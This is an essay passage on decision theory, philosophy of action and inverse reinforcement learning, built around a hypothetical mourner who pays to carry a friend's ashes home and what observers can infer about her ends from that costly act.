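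Filipović, in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, also criticises attempts to rescue the axioms by redescription, including attempts to defend transitivity this way. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) takes the Humean side, arguing that decision theory starts from a representation that is supposed to capture everything relevant to the agent, so whether that representation is legitimate is a question outside the theory. If so, Broome's argument does not refute the moderate Humean view, though it shows that decision theorists need an account of how to represent a problem.

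This defence is right about the division of labour, but it doesn't tell us when we have represented Ada correctly. We can test this by checking whether a single description accounts for many of her choices. We have already used her utilities of 0.7 and 0.3 to work out which gambles she should accept and how likely the journey must be to succeed before she sets out. If her choices follow this pattern, "promise kept" is more than a new label for what she did. If we need a new description after every choice, the critics are right. The test shows whether keeping the promise is one of Ada's ends, but not whether it is a reasonable end to have.

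### Commitment

Sen also objected that economists give each person a single ranking and expect it to reflect her interests, represent her welfare, summarise her idea of what she should do and describe what she chooses. The "rational fool" of his title is someone with no use for these distinctions. To describe other people, he introduced the concepts of sympathy and commitment.

Sen distinguishes commitment from sympathy, which is concern for others that directly affects one's own welfare. In his example, if knowing that people are being tortured makes you sick, that is sympathy. If it doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think the torture is wrong and are ready to act to stop it, that is commitment. Sen called action based on sympathy egoistic in an important sense, because a person who is pleased by others' pleasure may serve her own utility by helping them. A committed person may choose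 an option that she expects to leave her worse off than another would.

A sacrifice for the dead separates the two concepts unusually well. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, argues that sympathy in Sen's sense relates one person's welfare to another's, so a mistaken belief that a friend is happy doesn't produce it, however good the belief feels. When someone considers helping a friend out of sympathy, Peacock represents what she expects to gain as:

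probability that the friend's welfare rises × the resulting gain in her own welfare

Ada thinks Ben no longer exists, so she puts the probability at zero and can't expect any gain of this kind. If her motive is one of the two, it must be commitment.

Commitment can limit how an agent pursues her ends. Ada may prefer staying at home to travelling but not treat staying as an option, just as a judge may want to acquit a friend but not treat acquittal as an option. She then chooses the best remaining option. Suppose she could instead spend 10,000 on the fares of two other mourners who would otherwise break similar promises. If her end is that people keep their promises to the dead, she should give them the money, because two kept promises are better than one, but if she is committed to keeping her own promise, she goes to Ben's village.

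A defender of utility functions can answer that Ada's end is for Ada herself to keep her promises. This end leads to the same choice as the commitment does, so an observer would find it hard to tell the two apart. Peacock concludes that Sen's distinction between sympathy and commitment depends on a person's reason for acting rather than on the welfare she expects, and much the same seems true here. Ada might travel because she wants the promise kept, or she might prefer to stay at home but travel because she believes she must.

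In *Why Exactly Is Commitment Important for Rationality?* (2005), Sen held that a person can follow rules that go beyond the pursuit of her own goals, even when those goals include the good of others. Critics find this hard to understand because even the most altruistic agent can't pursue other people's goals without making them her own, so pursuing one's own goals seems to be part of acting at all. *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (2005) sets out this objection and defends Sen's view by arguing that some goals are shared and can't be broken down into individual goals.

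That might describe Ada and Ben if they had planned the journey together at his bedside. They would have shared the goal, and Ada would now be doing her part. But it is harder to see how two people can share a goal when one of them is dead, and if Ben merely asked and Ada agreed, they may never have shared it.

### Out of grief

A commitment is still a kind of reason, but the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse argued in "Arational Actions" (1991) that people often act intentionally for no reason at all. Bennett reports that her examples include jumping for joy, ruffling someone's hair out of affection, covering one's face in the dark from shame, and caressing a dead person's clothes in grief. Other mourners tear their own clothes. These are all actions because the person controls what she does, but she doesn't do them to bring anything about, and she wouldn't do them without the emotion.

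Hursthouse argued against the standard model of action in philosophy, on which an agent acts because she wants something and believes that the act will help her get it. One of her examples is a jealous woman who gouges out the eyes in a photograph of her rival. To fit the model, the woman would have to believe she is hurting her rival, which is absurd. A mourner who strokes a dead person's coat doesn't believe that its owner will feel it either. Hursthouse called such acts arational rather than irrational, because there is usually nothing wrong with them, and explained them simply as acts done out of grief or joy.

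Michael Smith, a defender of the standard model, replied that a desire and a belief are easy to find if we accept simple ones. The mourner wants to stroke the coat and believes that moving her hand in a certain way is stroking it. Ada wants to take Ben's ashes home and believes that boarding this bus will help her do so. Smith admitted that such an explanation is "distinctly unsatisfying" until we add the emotion. Bennett thinks it explains almost nothing, because we still want to know why the mourner wanted to stroke the coat.

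Smith's reply preserves the claim that every intentional act involves some desire and some belief. But it doesn't attribute a further end to Ada, and it applies to any act that a person can want to perform, so it can be criticized as empty, just as unlimited redescription can.

Hursthouse's account fits touching a coat better than it fits Ada's journey. Most of what Ada does on the way is plainly a means, since she queues for a visa to enter the country and crosses the country to reach the village. Hursthouse could say at most that the journey as a whole is arational and its parts are means to completing it. Ada's grief would also have to last through weeks of preparation, even while she is thinking only about luggage allowances. Some grief does last that long, and strong emotion sometimes makes people more controlled, as the philosopher Joseph Raz pointed out. But a person who has made and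 carried out a complicated plan can usually say what seemed good about it, and "I was sad" seems an incomplete answer.

### What the journey stands for

Robert Nozick held in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993) that an act can have utility through what it stands for, apart from anything it causes. He called this symbolic utility. For example, many people vote although a single vote has almost no chance of changing the result. One explanation is that voting stands for being a citizen, and some of the value they attach to being a citizen passes to the act. Symbolic utility isn't weighted by probability, because an act doesn't make the thing it stands for more likely.

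Nozick added symbolic utility (SU) to causal expected utility (CEU), which counts an act's effects, and evidential expected utility (EEU), which counts its value as news. He called the weighted sum of all three the decision value of the act:

DV(act) = Wc × CEU(act) + We × EEU(act) + Ws × SU(act)

Suppose that loyal people have lasting friendships and disloyal people don't, and that such friendships are worth 0.4 to Ada. Whether she is loyal is already settled, and she thinks the chance that she is loyal is one half. Going wouldn't make her loyal, but it would be evidence that she is, raising the probability to 0.75, while staying would lower it to 0.25. The money is worth 0.3, as before. Suppose also that the journey stands for loyalty to Ben, which gives it a symbolic utility of 0.5.

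| | Go | Stay |
|---|---|---|
| Causal expected utility | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5 |
| Evidential expected utility | 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3 | 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.4 |
| Symbolic utility | 0.5 | 0 |

On either kind of expected utility alone, she should stay at home. With weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, the decision values are:

DV(go) = 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.34

DV(stay) = 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.28

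So she goes. But if we move a tenth of the weight from symbolic to causal utility, going is worth 0.31 and staying 0.33, so she stays. With the evidential weight fixed at 0.2 and the three weights summing to 1, she goes only if the symbolic weight is above 0.325.

It is hard to see where such a number could come from. Nozick did have some evidence for the first two weights, on causal and evidential reasoning, from Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would also take an open box containing a thousand dollars. Causal reasoning favours taking both boxes, while evidential reasoning favours taking only the closed one. Nozick observed that people's confidence depends on the sums. When the open box contains one dollar instead of a thousand, many who would have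 taken both boxes are tempted to leave it behind. This suggests that they give some weight to each way of reasoning.

We have no comparable test for determining the symbolic weight. Only the product of the weight and the symbolic utility affects Ada's choice, so a weight of 0.4 on a utility of 0.5 has the same effect as a weight of 0.2 on a utility of 1. We could choose any pair for which the formula predicts that she goes to the village, and then say that the formula explains why she went.

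Another objection, from the philosopher Gerald Gaus, is that payoffs in game theory are supposed to include everything a player cares about. If Ada cares what her journey stands for, that belongs in the utility of the outcome and needs no separate term. Nozick had anticipated this and argued that the meaning of an act depends on its alternatives, so we can't attach a fixed amount to the act and add it on. Travelling to the village when the trip costs 10,000 may stand for loyalty, while going on a free trip may stand for very little. He was right about this, but an outcome can include the option the person turned down, as in Maurice's case. A theorist who allows outcomes such as "went when she could have kept 10,000" can reproduce Nozick's choices without his third term, but risks making the theory empty again.

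Cooper (2008), in *Nozick, Ramsey, and Symbolic Utility*, defended Nozick by going back to Frank Ramsey's foundational work. In 1926, Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher, worked out how to measure a person's beliefs and desires together from the bets she would accept. His method required a proposition that she doesn't care about for its own sake, which he called ethically neutral. The outcome of a coin toss usually meets this condition. If Ada doesn't mind whether she wins a holiday on heads or on tails, she must think heads and tails are equally likely.

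If Ada bets instead on whether Ben's ashes are in the village, she may think both answers equally likely and still prefer to win the holiday if the ashes are there, because she wouldn't enjoy a holiday after failing Ben. Her bets then reflect how much she cares about the proposition as well as how likely she thinks it is. Ramsey therefore had to recognise that people care about some propositions in themselves before he could measure anything. Cooper infers that something like symbolic utility is part of what we use to construct expected utility, so we can neither reduce symbolic utility to expected utility nor ignore it. He concludes that decision value should replace expected utility as the central idea of normative decision theory, and that expected utility is a good enough approximation when nothing symbolic is at stake.

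The parallel with Ramsey is a good reply to the objection that symbolic value is a strange late addition to a theory about ordinary goods such as money and holidays. But it doesn't supply the weights or show that Ada's concern is symbolic. A proposition about Ben's ashes would also fail to be neutral for her if getting them to the village were one of her ends.

Symbolic utility can also attach to acts that do nobody any good. A compulsive hand-washer may wash because clean hands stand for freedom from guilt. Knowing this helps us understand him, but we don't conclude that he should carry on. Nozick's formula gives Ada's journey a value if it stands for something she values, but it doesn't determine whether the journey is a fitting symbol of loyalty or deserves 10,000.

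### Doing justice to a loss

In *Expressive Actions*, the philosopher Christopher Bennett tries to explain what makes such an act fitting, beginning with his grandfather's funeral. The funeral director asked whether Bennett and his brothers would carry the coffin or leave it to the staff, and they decided to carry it. Bennett considers the reasons they might have had. It was the done thing, it continued an old tradition, and their mother would have wanted it. It might also have relieved their feelings or shown other people how they felt. He accepts that some of these were good reasons, but thinks they leave out the main one, which was to honour the man who had died. For example, their mother's wish seemed natural to them only because they shared her sense that carrying him was right.

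Bennett thinks that carrying his grandfather's coffin had a purpose, which was to do justice to the importance of the loss, but that it wasn't a means to anything further. The act suited this purpose because it was the last chance to do anything for his grandfather, it was intimate, and the weight required self-control when self-control was difficult. He adds that his grandfather could no longer notice any of this. He thinks Hursthouse's spontaneous cases are habitual versions of the same thing. For example, people ruffle a child's hair, but not an adult stranger's, because the gesture captures what it is to look down on someone with affection.

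Bennett (2022), in *Could There Be Expressive Reasons?*, turned this into a theory with three claims. The first is that people have reason to mark certain situations, such as a death, a wrong or a great kindness, whether or not they have any reason to change them. Otherwise people's attention would pass straight to the next thing that needed it. The second is that one can mark a situation well or badly. Moping, for example, is a bad way to express joy. The third is that an act marks a situation well when features of the act correspond to what matters in the situation. An embrace at a station does this because it brings close a person one wants close.

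Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski, who deny that expressive reasons are a separate kind of reason, assume that expression is a conventional way of communicating with an audience. Bennett replies that expression doesn't need an audience, since we can have reason to thank or apologise to someone privately, without addressing anything to them. He also rejects the idea that the point is to change one's own state of mind, which would make mourning look self-indulgent. Ada herself carries Ben's remains to the place he came from and leaves them there in secret, so Bennett's theory fits her journey better than any account based on social meaning.

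The theory of expressive reasons explains less about the promise. Bennett lists reasons that arise from earlier undertakings as a separate kind, and says that expressive reasons can apply to people who have undertaken nothing. If Ada had never promised, she would still have had a loss to mark, and might have marked it by planting a tree. The theory could treat the promise as part of the situation she is marking, since she gave it to a dying man who trusted her, but that explanation depends heavily on the claim that only keeping the promise would be adequate. The theory also provides no way to weigh an expressive reason against 10,000.

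At funerals, the acts that people find important are often those in which they behave as though they could still look after the dead. Bennett admits that he also doesn't know why this symbol in particular should have such power. He allows that the right symbols may vary between cultures, and he leaves open whether such practices have some deeper justification, perhaps in the good effects of having them.

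In the terms used above, Bennett's account describes an end. If Ada carries the urn for the sake of doing justice to Ben's death, then she values doing justice to it for its own sake, and a utility function over histories can include that. Bennett also explains why someone might have such an end, which the utility function doesn't do.

### Mozi and Xunzi on mourning

Chinese philosophers were arguing about the effects of mourning and what it expresses more than two thousand years ago. Followers of Confucius mourned a parent for three years. A mourner lived in a hut, slept on straw with a clod of earth for a pillow, and ate so little that he might need a stick to stand. Wealthy families also buried their dead in several coffins with jade, silk and weapons.

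Mozi, who founded a rival school in the fifth century BCE, judged these customs by their results. A chapter on moderation in funerals, in the book that bears his name, argues that elaborate burial and long mourning make the poor poorer, the population smaller and the state more disordered, because families bury their wealth, farmers miss the planting season, officials neglect their work, and husbands and wives live apart. Mozi recommended a coffin three inches thick and a grave deep enough to keep in the smell, and said the family should then go back to work.

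Mozi asked why gentlemen kept up elaborate funerals and long mourning if these customs did so much harm. He answered that people mistake what they are used to for what is right. The people of Yiqu, for example, burned their dead parents and said that they were ascending with the smoke. The Yiqu and the Chinese found each other's funerals equally strange. Mozi was explaining the practices of a whole society by habit. This is a good argument against anyone who defends a rite only because it is customary, but it doesn't show that the mourners had no better reason.

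The Confucian philosopher Xunzi explained mourning in his discourse on ritual, in the third century BCE. He wrote that the length of mourning is set by the strength of the emotion. Even birds that have lost a mate return to the place and cry out, and human beings feel more than birds do. If a parent died in the morning, some people would forget them by evening, while others would never stop grieving without a set limit. The rites give both kinds of people a form to follow and a time to stop, which in practice came in the twenty-fifth month.

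Xunzi didn't think that funeral rites benefited the dead. He described unusable grave goods, such as untuned zithers, which he saw as a way of treating the dead as though they were alive while acknowledging that they weren't. He wrote that gentlemen regard sacrifices to the dead as part of the human way, while ordinary people think they serve ghosts. Mozi argued that ghosts exist, but he wanted cheap funerals, partly because expensive ones left too little for offerings to the spirits. Xunzi defended costly rites even though he doubted that the dead could act, so belief in ghosts doesn't explain why the two disagreed about funerals.

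Ada resembles Xunzi's gentleman, who performs the rite without believing that it helps the dead. Mozi would presumably have told her to bury the urn near home. But Xunzi also defended the rites partly for their effects, since he thought they kept grief within bounds and helped hold society together. A private journey made at one dying man's request does little for society, but Xunzi's argument that grief needs a form still applies to Ada, because a journey with a destination provides one.

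### If the facts changed

These accounts can all explain the journey Ada makes, but they often disagree about what she would do in other circumstances. Suppose Ben cared only that his ashes reached the village, not who took them. We can then change one fact at a time: a courier offers to deliver the urn for free, a letter turns up in which Ben releases Ada from her promise, her grief passes before she leaves, or the cost rises from 10,000 to 25,000.

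| Why Ada makes the journey | Free courier | Letter from Ben | Grief passes | Cost rises to 25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the promise is one of her ends | Uses the courier | Stays | Goes | Stays |
| She is committed to keeping it | Uses the courier | Stays | Goes | Goes if she can pay |
| She acts out of grief | Goes | Goes | Stays | Depends on her grief |
| The journey stands for loyalty | May go herself | May still go | Goes | May go more willingly |
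| She is marking her loss | Goes herself | Goes, or marks it in another way | Probably goes | Looks for a cheaper way to mark it |

The entries in the last column follow from our earlier figures for Ada. If 10,000 is worth 0.3 to her and every unit counts equally, 25,000 is worth 0.75, which is more than the 0.7 that the promise is worth. So an Ada who treats the promise as an end like any other gives up once the price passes about 23,300. A committed Ada doesn't make that comparison. For an Ada who values the journey as a symbol, a higher price may even strengthen the reason to go, because a larger sacrifice can stand for greater loyalty.

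The courier case distinguishes people who want a result from people who want to do something themselves. Bennett and his brothers could have left the coffin to the funeral director's staff, the equivalent of a free courier, but they carried it themselves because they didn't want to leave it to people they were paying. The letter case distinguishes wanting to keep the promise from wanting the ashes to be in Ben's village. If Ada's end was for Ben to lie there, and the promise only told her that he wanted this, she might read the letter and still go.

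Marking a loss without grief is the least clear case. On Bennett's theory, the death still warrants acknowledgement after Ada has stopped grieving, so she still has a reason to go. But he thinks a person who apologises without feeling bad hasn't properly apologised. By the same reasoning, if Ada goes to the village and feels nothing there, she will have kept her promise to Ben without properly mourning him.

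## Inferring another agent's ends from a costly act

An onlooker who sees Ada set out has to work backwards from the journey to its purpose. Machine learning researchers call this kind of problem inverse reinforcement learning, because it reverses ordinary reinforcement learning by starting from the behaviour and searching for the reward function behind it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They thought it could help a machine learn a skill from an expert, or help scientists find out what a natural system is maximising.

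Ng and Russell assumed that the observed behaviour is optimal. Many reward functions can fit the same behaviour under this assumption, including one that gives every outcome the same number, since it makes any behaviour optimal. The assumption can also mislead an observer when the agent makes mistakes. If Ada gets on the wrong bus, an observer who assumes her behaviour is optimal has to conclude that she wanted to be on it.

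### The Boltzmann model

Most later work allows for slips by treating choice as a matter of probability. In the Boltzmann model, which takes its name from a formula of the same shape in physics, the probability of an act grows with its expected utility:

P(act) = exp(β × EU(act)) / sum over all available acts of exp(β × EU(act))

The number β measures how reliably the agent chooses well. If β is 0, every act is equally likely. As β grows, the agent picks the best act more often, and serious mistakes become much rarer than small ones. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) uses the formula to estimate from a language model's actions how much it values the states it can reach.

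When there are only two acts, the formula depends only on the gap between their expected utilities:

P(go) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (EU(go) − EU(stay))))

We can now compare two explanations of the journey. Hypothesis 1 is that keeping the promise is one of Ada's ends, with the utilities we derived from her choices between lotteries, 0.7 for going and 0.3 for staying. Hypothesis 2 is that she values only the money, so going is worth 0 and staying 0.3. To keep the calculation short, we assume that the journey is sure to succeed. The onlooker starts out thinking the two hypotheses equally likely, and then sees her go. If β is 10, Bayes' theorem gives:

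P(hypothesis 1, given that she goes) = (0.5 × 0.982) / (0.5 × 0.982 + 0.5 × 0.047) ≈ 0.95

| | β = 10 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that she goes if the promise is an end | 0.982 | 0.599 |
| Probability that she goes if she values only money | 0.047 | 0.426 |
| Probability that the promise is an end, once she has gone | 95% | 58% |

When β is 1, Ada chooses so erratically that she would often make the journey even if she had no reason to, so the onlooker learns little from one journey. The onlooker would need to see nine such choices, all in favour of a promise, to become as confident as they would be after one choice when β is 10.

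The result also depends on what the onlooker believed beforehand. An onlooker who gave hypothesis 1 a one in ten chance would raise that to about 70% after seeing a reliable Ada go. One who had ruled it out completely would never come to believe it, because Bayesian updating multiplies the prior probability, and zero times any number is zero.

### What the price adds

The model also shows why an onlooker can infer more about an agent's ends from a costly act than from a cheap one. Below, β is 10, every unit of money counts equally, and the onlooker again starts with even odds.

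| Price of the journey | Goes if the promise is an end | Goes if she values only money | Promise is an end, once she has gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.999 | 0.500 | 67% |
| 5,000 | 0.996 | 0.182 | 85% |
| 10,000 | 0.982 | 0.047 | 95% |
| 20,000 | 0.731 | 0.002 | 99.7% |

When the journey is free, an Ada who cares only about money is indifferent between going and staying, so her going is weak evidence of loyalty. As the price rises, caring only about money becomes an untenable explanation for her going. The strength of the evidence depends on how much the price matters to Ada. If she is a millionaire, 10,000 may matter so little that the first row describes her better than the third.

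An onlooker can be highly confident in one of two explanations even when it is a poor one. At a price of 25,000, Ada has only about a 38% chance of going under hypothesis 1, yet if she goes, that still strongly favors hypothesis 1 over hypothesis 2. But she would be more likely to go if she were committed than under either hypothesis, and an onlooker who never considered commitment would miss this.

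### A mistaken belief that predicts the same journey

Hypothesis 3 is that Ada wants only money and wrongly believes that Ben left about 23,300 with a notary in the village for whoever brings his ashes. On her scale that sum is worth 0.7, so she expects 0.7 from going and 0.3 from staying, as in hypothesis 1. If the onlooker starts with equal odds on all three hypotheses and β is 10, seeing her book the journey leaves hypotheses 1 and 3 at 49% each and hypothesis 2 at 2%. Watching her more closely as she packs the urn won't help the onlooker distinguish hypothesis 1 from hypothesis 3, because she would pack the same way under both.

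To consider hypothesis 3 at all, the onlooker has to infer beliefs and ends together. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) sets out a calculation of this kind. Leaving out changes in the surroundings, it amounts to:

P(goal and beliefs, given the acts) is proportional to P(goal) × P(beliefs) × P(acts, given the goal and beliefs)

Many combinations of a goal and a belief can make the last term high. To separate them, we have to change the belief and see whether the behaviour changes. Suppose the notary writes to tell Ada that there is no money while she can still cancel her booking for free, and she believes him. Under hypothesis 1 the letter makes no difference, and she goes with probability 0.982. Under hypothesis 3 her expected utility from going falls to 0, so she goes with probability 0.047. The probability of hypothesis 1 rises to about 95% if she travels, and that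 of hypothesis 3 rises to about 94% if she cancels.

If the letter arrives after Ada has paid, a disappointed fortune-hunter has nothing more to lose by travelling and goes half the time. Seeing Ada continue would then raise the probability of hypothesis 1 to only about 66%. The onlooker could also follow her to the village and see whether she asks for the notary.

Other false beliefs are harder to test. If Ada thought that Ben's ghost was watching, no letter could show her that it wasn't. The psychologist Jara-Ettinger and his co-authors point out that people may also be unsure or mistaken about what they want. This affects when an action reveals a preference, and whether the person will act the same way again. Someone who orders a dish for the first time may only be guessing that they will like it. Ada can bury Ben only once, so to see whether her end is stable, an onlooker would have to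 watch how she treats other promises.

### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

These calculations all assume that Ada tends to choose what serves her ends, given her beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed what happens if we drop that assumption. They split an agent into a reward function, which says what the agent wants, and a "planner", which turns wants into behaviour and contains all the agent's skill, bias and error. An agent's policy is what comes out when we feed the reward function into the planner:

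planner(reward function) = policy

An observer sees the policy and has to infer the planner and the reward function from it. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces the same policy. Any end is therefore compatible with anything Ada does, if we assume nothing about how well she pursues it.

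This sounds like a trick that a preference for simple explanations should rule out, but Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that it doesn't. They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. These are some of the explanations that fit everything Ada does:

| What Ada wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
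| The promise kept, and her money | She mostly picks what serves her ends |
| Nothing | She does what she does, whatever she wants |
| To do exactly what she does in each situation | She picks whatever gives the most reward at once |
| Not to do what she does in each situation | She picks whatever gives the least reward at once |
| The promise broken, and her money gone | She mostly picks what defeats her ends |

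Any explanation that fits Ada must contain enough information to work out her policy, since we can run its planner on its reward function. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy itself. We can build the three explanations in the middle of the table by taking that description and adding a few lines of code, which puts them close to the shortest possible. We get the last explanation from the first by putting a minus sign in front of her ends and another in front of her planner, so the two are about equally simple. In the Boltzmann model, the minus signs cancel:

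exp((−β) × (−EU)) = exp(β × EU)

A loyal Ada who chooses well and a treacherous Ada who reliably chooses badly therefore behave identically, down to the probability of every slip.

More observation won't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assumed an observer who already knows what the agent would do in every situation. For Ada, that includes what she would do if a courier offered to take the urn for free, or if the notary wrote to her. This makes the problem worse than the usual ambiguities of inverse reinforcement learning. One of these is the scale of utilities, which we don't need to determine because it is arbitrary. Another is how much more Ada would have paid, which we can't tell if we know only that she paid 10,000, but could find out by changing the price.

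The result depends on how we measure length. One could invent a programming language in which the sensible explanation of Ada is a single character and all the others are very long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that simple operations, such as adding a minus sign, have short programs. They also conjecture that the sensible explanation is considerably longer than the silly ones, partly because it would have to state how large each human bias is and why, for example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The conjecture is plausible, but the case against simplicity doesn't depend on it, because even if it is false, we can't distinguish an end from its opposite by preferring short explanations.

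This matters most to someone who wants to help. A friend who thinks Ada is loyal might buy her ticket, while one who thinks she is sabotaging herself might hide the urn. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to helpers who know nothing about the agent's ends. Whatever such a helper does, the agent could have ends under which the loss is at least half the largest loss that any helper could cause.

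### Assumptions that make inference possible

People judge each other's ends every day, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they haven't learned from observation. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as roughly rational behaviour and which ends are likely. They compare the need for these assumptions to Hume's argument that we can't derive an "ought" from an "is" without a further premise.

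Our three-hypothesis calculation already contained several such assumptions. We took β to be positive, which ruled out the treacherous Ada, and we considered only a few ends that a human being might plausibly have. An onlooker might add that people tend to regret their mistakes once they know the facts, or that what a calm person says about her own aims is usually true. Ada's satisfaction after the journey becomes evidence about her ends only with these additions, because otherwise a suitable planner could explain it away like the rest of her behaviour.

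Onlookers make different assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and other work in which basic intuitions about rationality varied between cultures. An onlooker from a society where nobody would pay anything for the dead might not consider that the promise could be an end. They would assume that Ada values money and consider only whether she is careful (β = 10) or careless (β = 1). If they started with even odds, seeing her make the journey would make them about 90% sure that she is careless. They would have applied the rules of probability correctly, but mistaken her loyalty for incompetence because neither of their hypotheses allowed for it.

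Researchers call this kind of error misspecification, meaning that the assumed model of choice is wrong. A well-known example is systematic bias, which the Boltzmann model treats as noise. A widower might sincerely want to visit his wife's grave but put it off every Sunday. If the visit is worth 0.2 more to him than staying in and β is 10, the chance under the model that he would miss ten Sundays in a row is less than one in a billion. An observer who trusts the model will conclude that he doesn't want to go.

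*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites Skalse and Abate's 2022 finding that an incorrect model of behaviour almost always leads to an incorrect reward function. It also cites work from 2023 showing that when actions vary continuously, as in steering a car, even a tiny error in the model can lead to an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. Nothing in the calculation reveals such an error. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that an observer with the wrong model still gets a well-defined reward function, but it need not be the agent's own.

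Some errors are fairly harmless. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers an expert who is slightly mistaken about the task or who acts more randomly than the learner assumes. In the second case the learner infers a rescaled reward, because behaviour depends only on β multiplied by utility. If people like Ada choose the journey 98% of the time, β times the utility gap is about 4. The gap could be 0.4 with a β of 10, or 0.8 with a β of 5, but the journey ranks higher either way.

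In the earlier table, changing β from 10 to 1 reduced the onlooker's confidence from 95% to 58%. β mattered more there because the onlooker had seen only one choice and was comparing hypotheses whose utilities we had fixed in advance. An observer who can estimate the utilities from many choices can compensate for a wrong β by rescaling them, but rescaling cannot correct a model that treats procrastination as indifference.

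One response to misspecification is to learn how people choose instead of assuming it. *Supervised Reward Inference* trains a system to infer rewards directly from behaviour, including behaviour that is far from optimal. But supervised learning needs examples with known answers, so someone must already have decided what the people in the examples wanted, and that decision depends on normative assumptions. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) relaxes a different assumption, that a person's way of choosing stays fixed while we watch. Allowing it to change is closer to how people behave in unfamiliar situations, since someone arranging their first funeral will probably make choices they wouldn't make at their third.

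### What infants and children infer from effort

Psychologists have tried to find out which assumptions people actually make about others' choices. In *The naïve utility calculus*, Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues propose that from a young age we assume others choose whatever brings the most reward relative to its cost. If so, even small children should be able to infer what someone values from the costs that person accepts.

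Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, tested whether 80 infants would judge how much an agent values a goal by the effort it will make to reach it. In the first of three experiments, the infants watched a cartoon character approach two others. To reach one of them, it jumped a low barrier but refused a medium one. To reach the other, it jumped the medium barrier but refused a high one. It therefore approached each equally often, and only the effort differed. Then the barriers disappeared and the character chose between the two. Infants tend to look longer at what they don't expect, and these infants looked longer when the character chose the one it had made less effort to reach.

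A longer jump also covers more distance, so Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with ramps of different steepness and then with gaps of different widths. Across the three experiments, the infants looked for an average of 27.0 seconds at the surprising choice and 21.6 seconds at the expected one. The repetition makes it unlikely that the infants were reacting to height or distance alone. But the only cost in the experiments was physical effort, and Liu and colleagues leave open whether infants understand costs such as risk or mental effort. The results may therefore not extend to a sacrifice of money for someone who is dead.

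Older children can use cost in more complicated ways. In *I'd do anything for a cookie (but I won't do that)*, Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2014) showed five- and six-year-olds a puppet called Ernie choosing between a banana and a slice of watermelon. When both were on a short box, he took the banana. When the banana was on a tall box that was hard to climb, he took the watermelon. He had chosen each treat once, but 12 of 16 children said he liked the banana best. In a control version, the treats were on the table beside the boxes, so Ernie didn't have to climb for either. Only 7 of 16 children picked the treat he had chosen when both were in the same place, about what we would expect from guessing.

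An act shows only that the reward was worth more than the cost, not how large either was. Sally may jump over a wall for a cookie because she loves cookies or because she is good at jumping. In a second experiment, the experimenter told children that Cookie Monster preferred cookies to crackers and that Grover liked both equally. Both puppets took the cookie when it was on the short box, but took the cracker from the short box when the cookie was on the tall one. Asked which puppet couldn't climb, 12 of 16 children named Cookie Monster, who had given up the treat he preferred. Grover lost nothing by taking the cracker, so his choice was weak evidence of whether he could climb. In another version, with clovers and daisies and the roles reversed, 13 of 16 children answered correctly.

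The children could also set up a test themselves. In a third experiment, they had to place one treat on each box to find out whether a puppet could climb, and 14 of 16 put the puppet's favourite on the tall one. The notary's letter likewise puts Ada in a situation where two explanations predict different choices. The experiments used small samples of children from one museum, and the puppets' tastes were as simple as possible. Still, the results suggest that people learn early to consider how much effort or sacrifice an act required of the person who did it.

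### Movements that achieve nothing

Ernie climbs to get a banana, but a bow or a dance step may not get anyone anything. In *Reasoning about 'irrational' actions*, Schachner and Carey (2013) studied how observers interpret such movements. They showed 128 American adults a cartoon character, Tim, who jumped, slid to one side and back, jumped again and slid to the other side. For 26 participants, the scene contained coloured balls and boxes, so that Tim appeared to be sorting the balls, and all 26 said he intended to sort them. The other 102 saw the same movements in an empty space. Of these, 50 said he intended the movements themselves, for example "to jump, and then slide", and only two said he had no intention.

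The participants' predictions matched their explanations. Of the 43 who thought the movements were the goal, 36 expected Tim to continue the pattern. Of the 26 who saw the same empty scene but thought he was after something else, only 15 did.

A third of the people who saw the empty scene supposed that Tim had a goal they couldn't see, such as looking over an obstacle or reaching an object above him. Onlookers who suspect that Ada has a hidden motive, such as a bequest, reason similarly. Seven participants thought Tim was dancing, and one thought he was performing a ritual.

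In a second experiment, a machine pushed Tim through the same movements while he was asleep. None of 30 participants said that moving was his goal, compared with 14 of 30 when he seemed to move by himself. The third experiment tested a rival theory, that people switch to a "ritual stance" when an action changes nothing. Tim held a star and jumped towards a box with a star on it. When he only jumped towards it, none of 30 participants saw the jumping as the goal. When he jumped towards it and back again, 10 of 30 did. When he jumped towards it, back and towards it again, 12 of 30 did, even though he had changed something by ending up nearer the box. Schachner and Carey concluded that people see an action as its own goal when it is clearly intentional and would be an inefficient way of achieving anything else.

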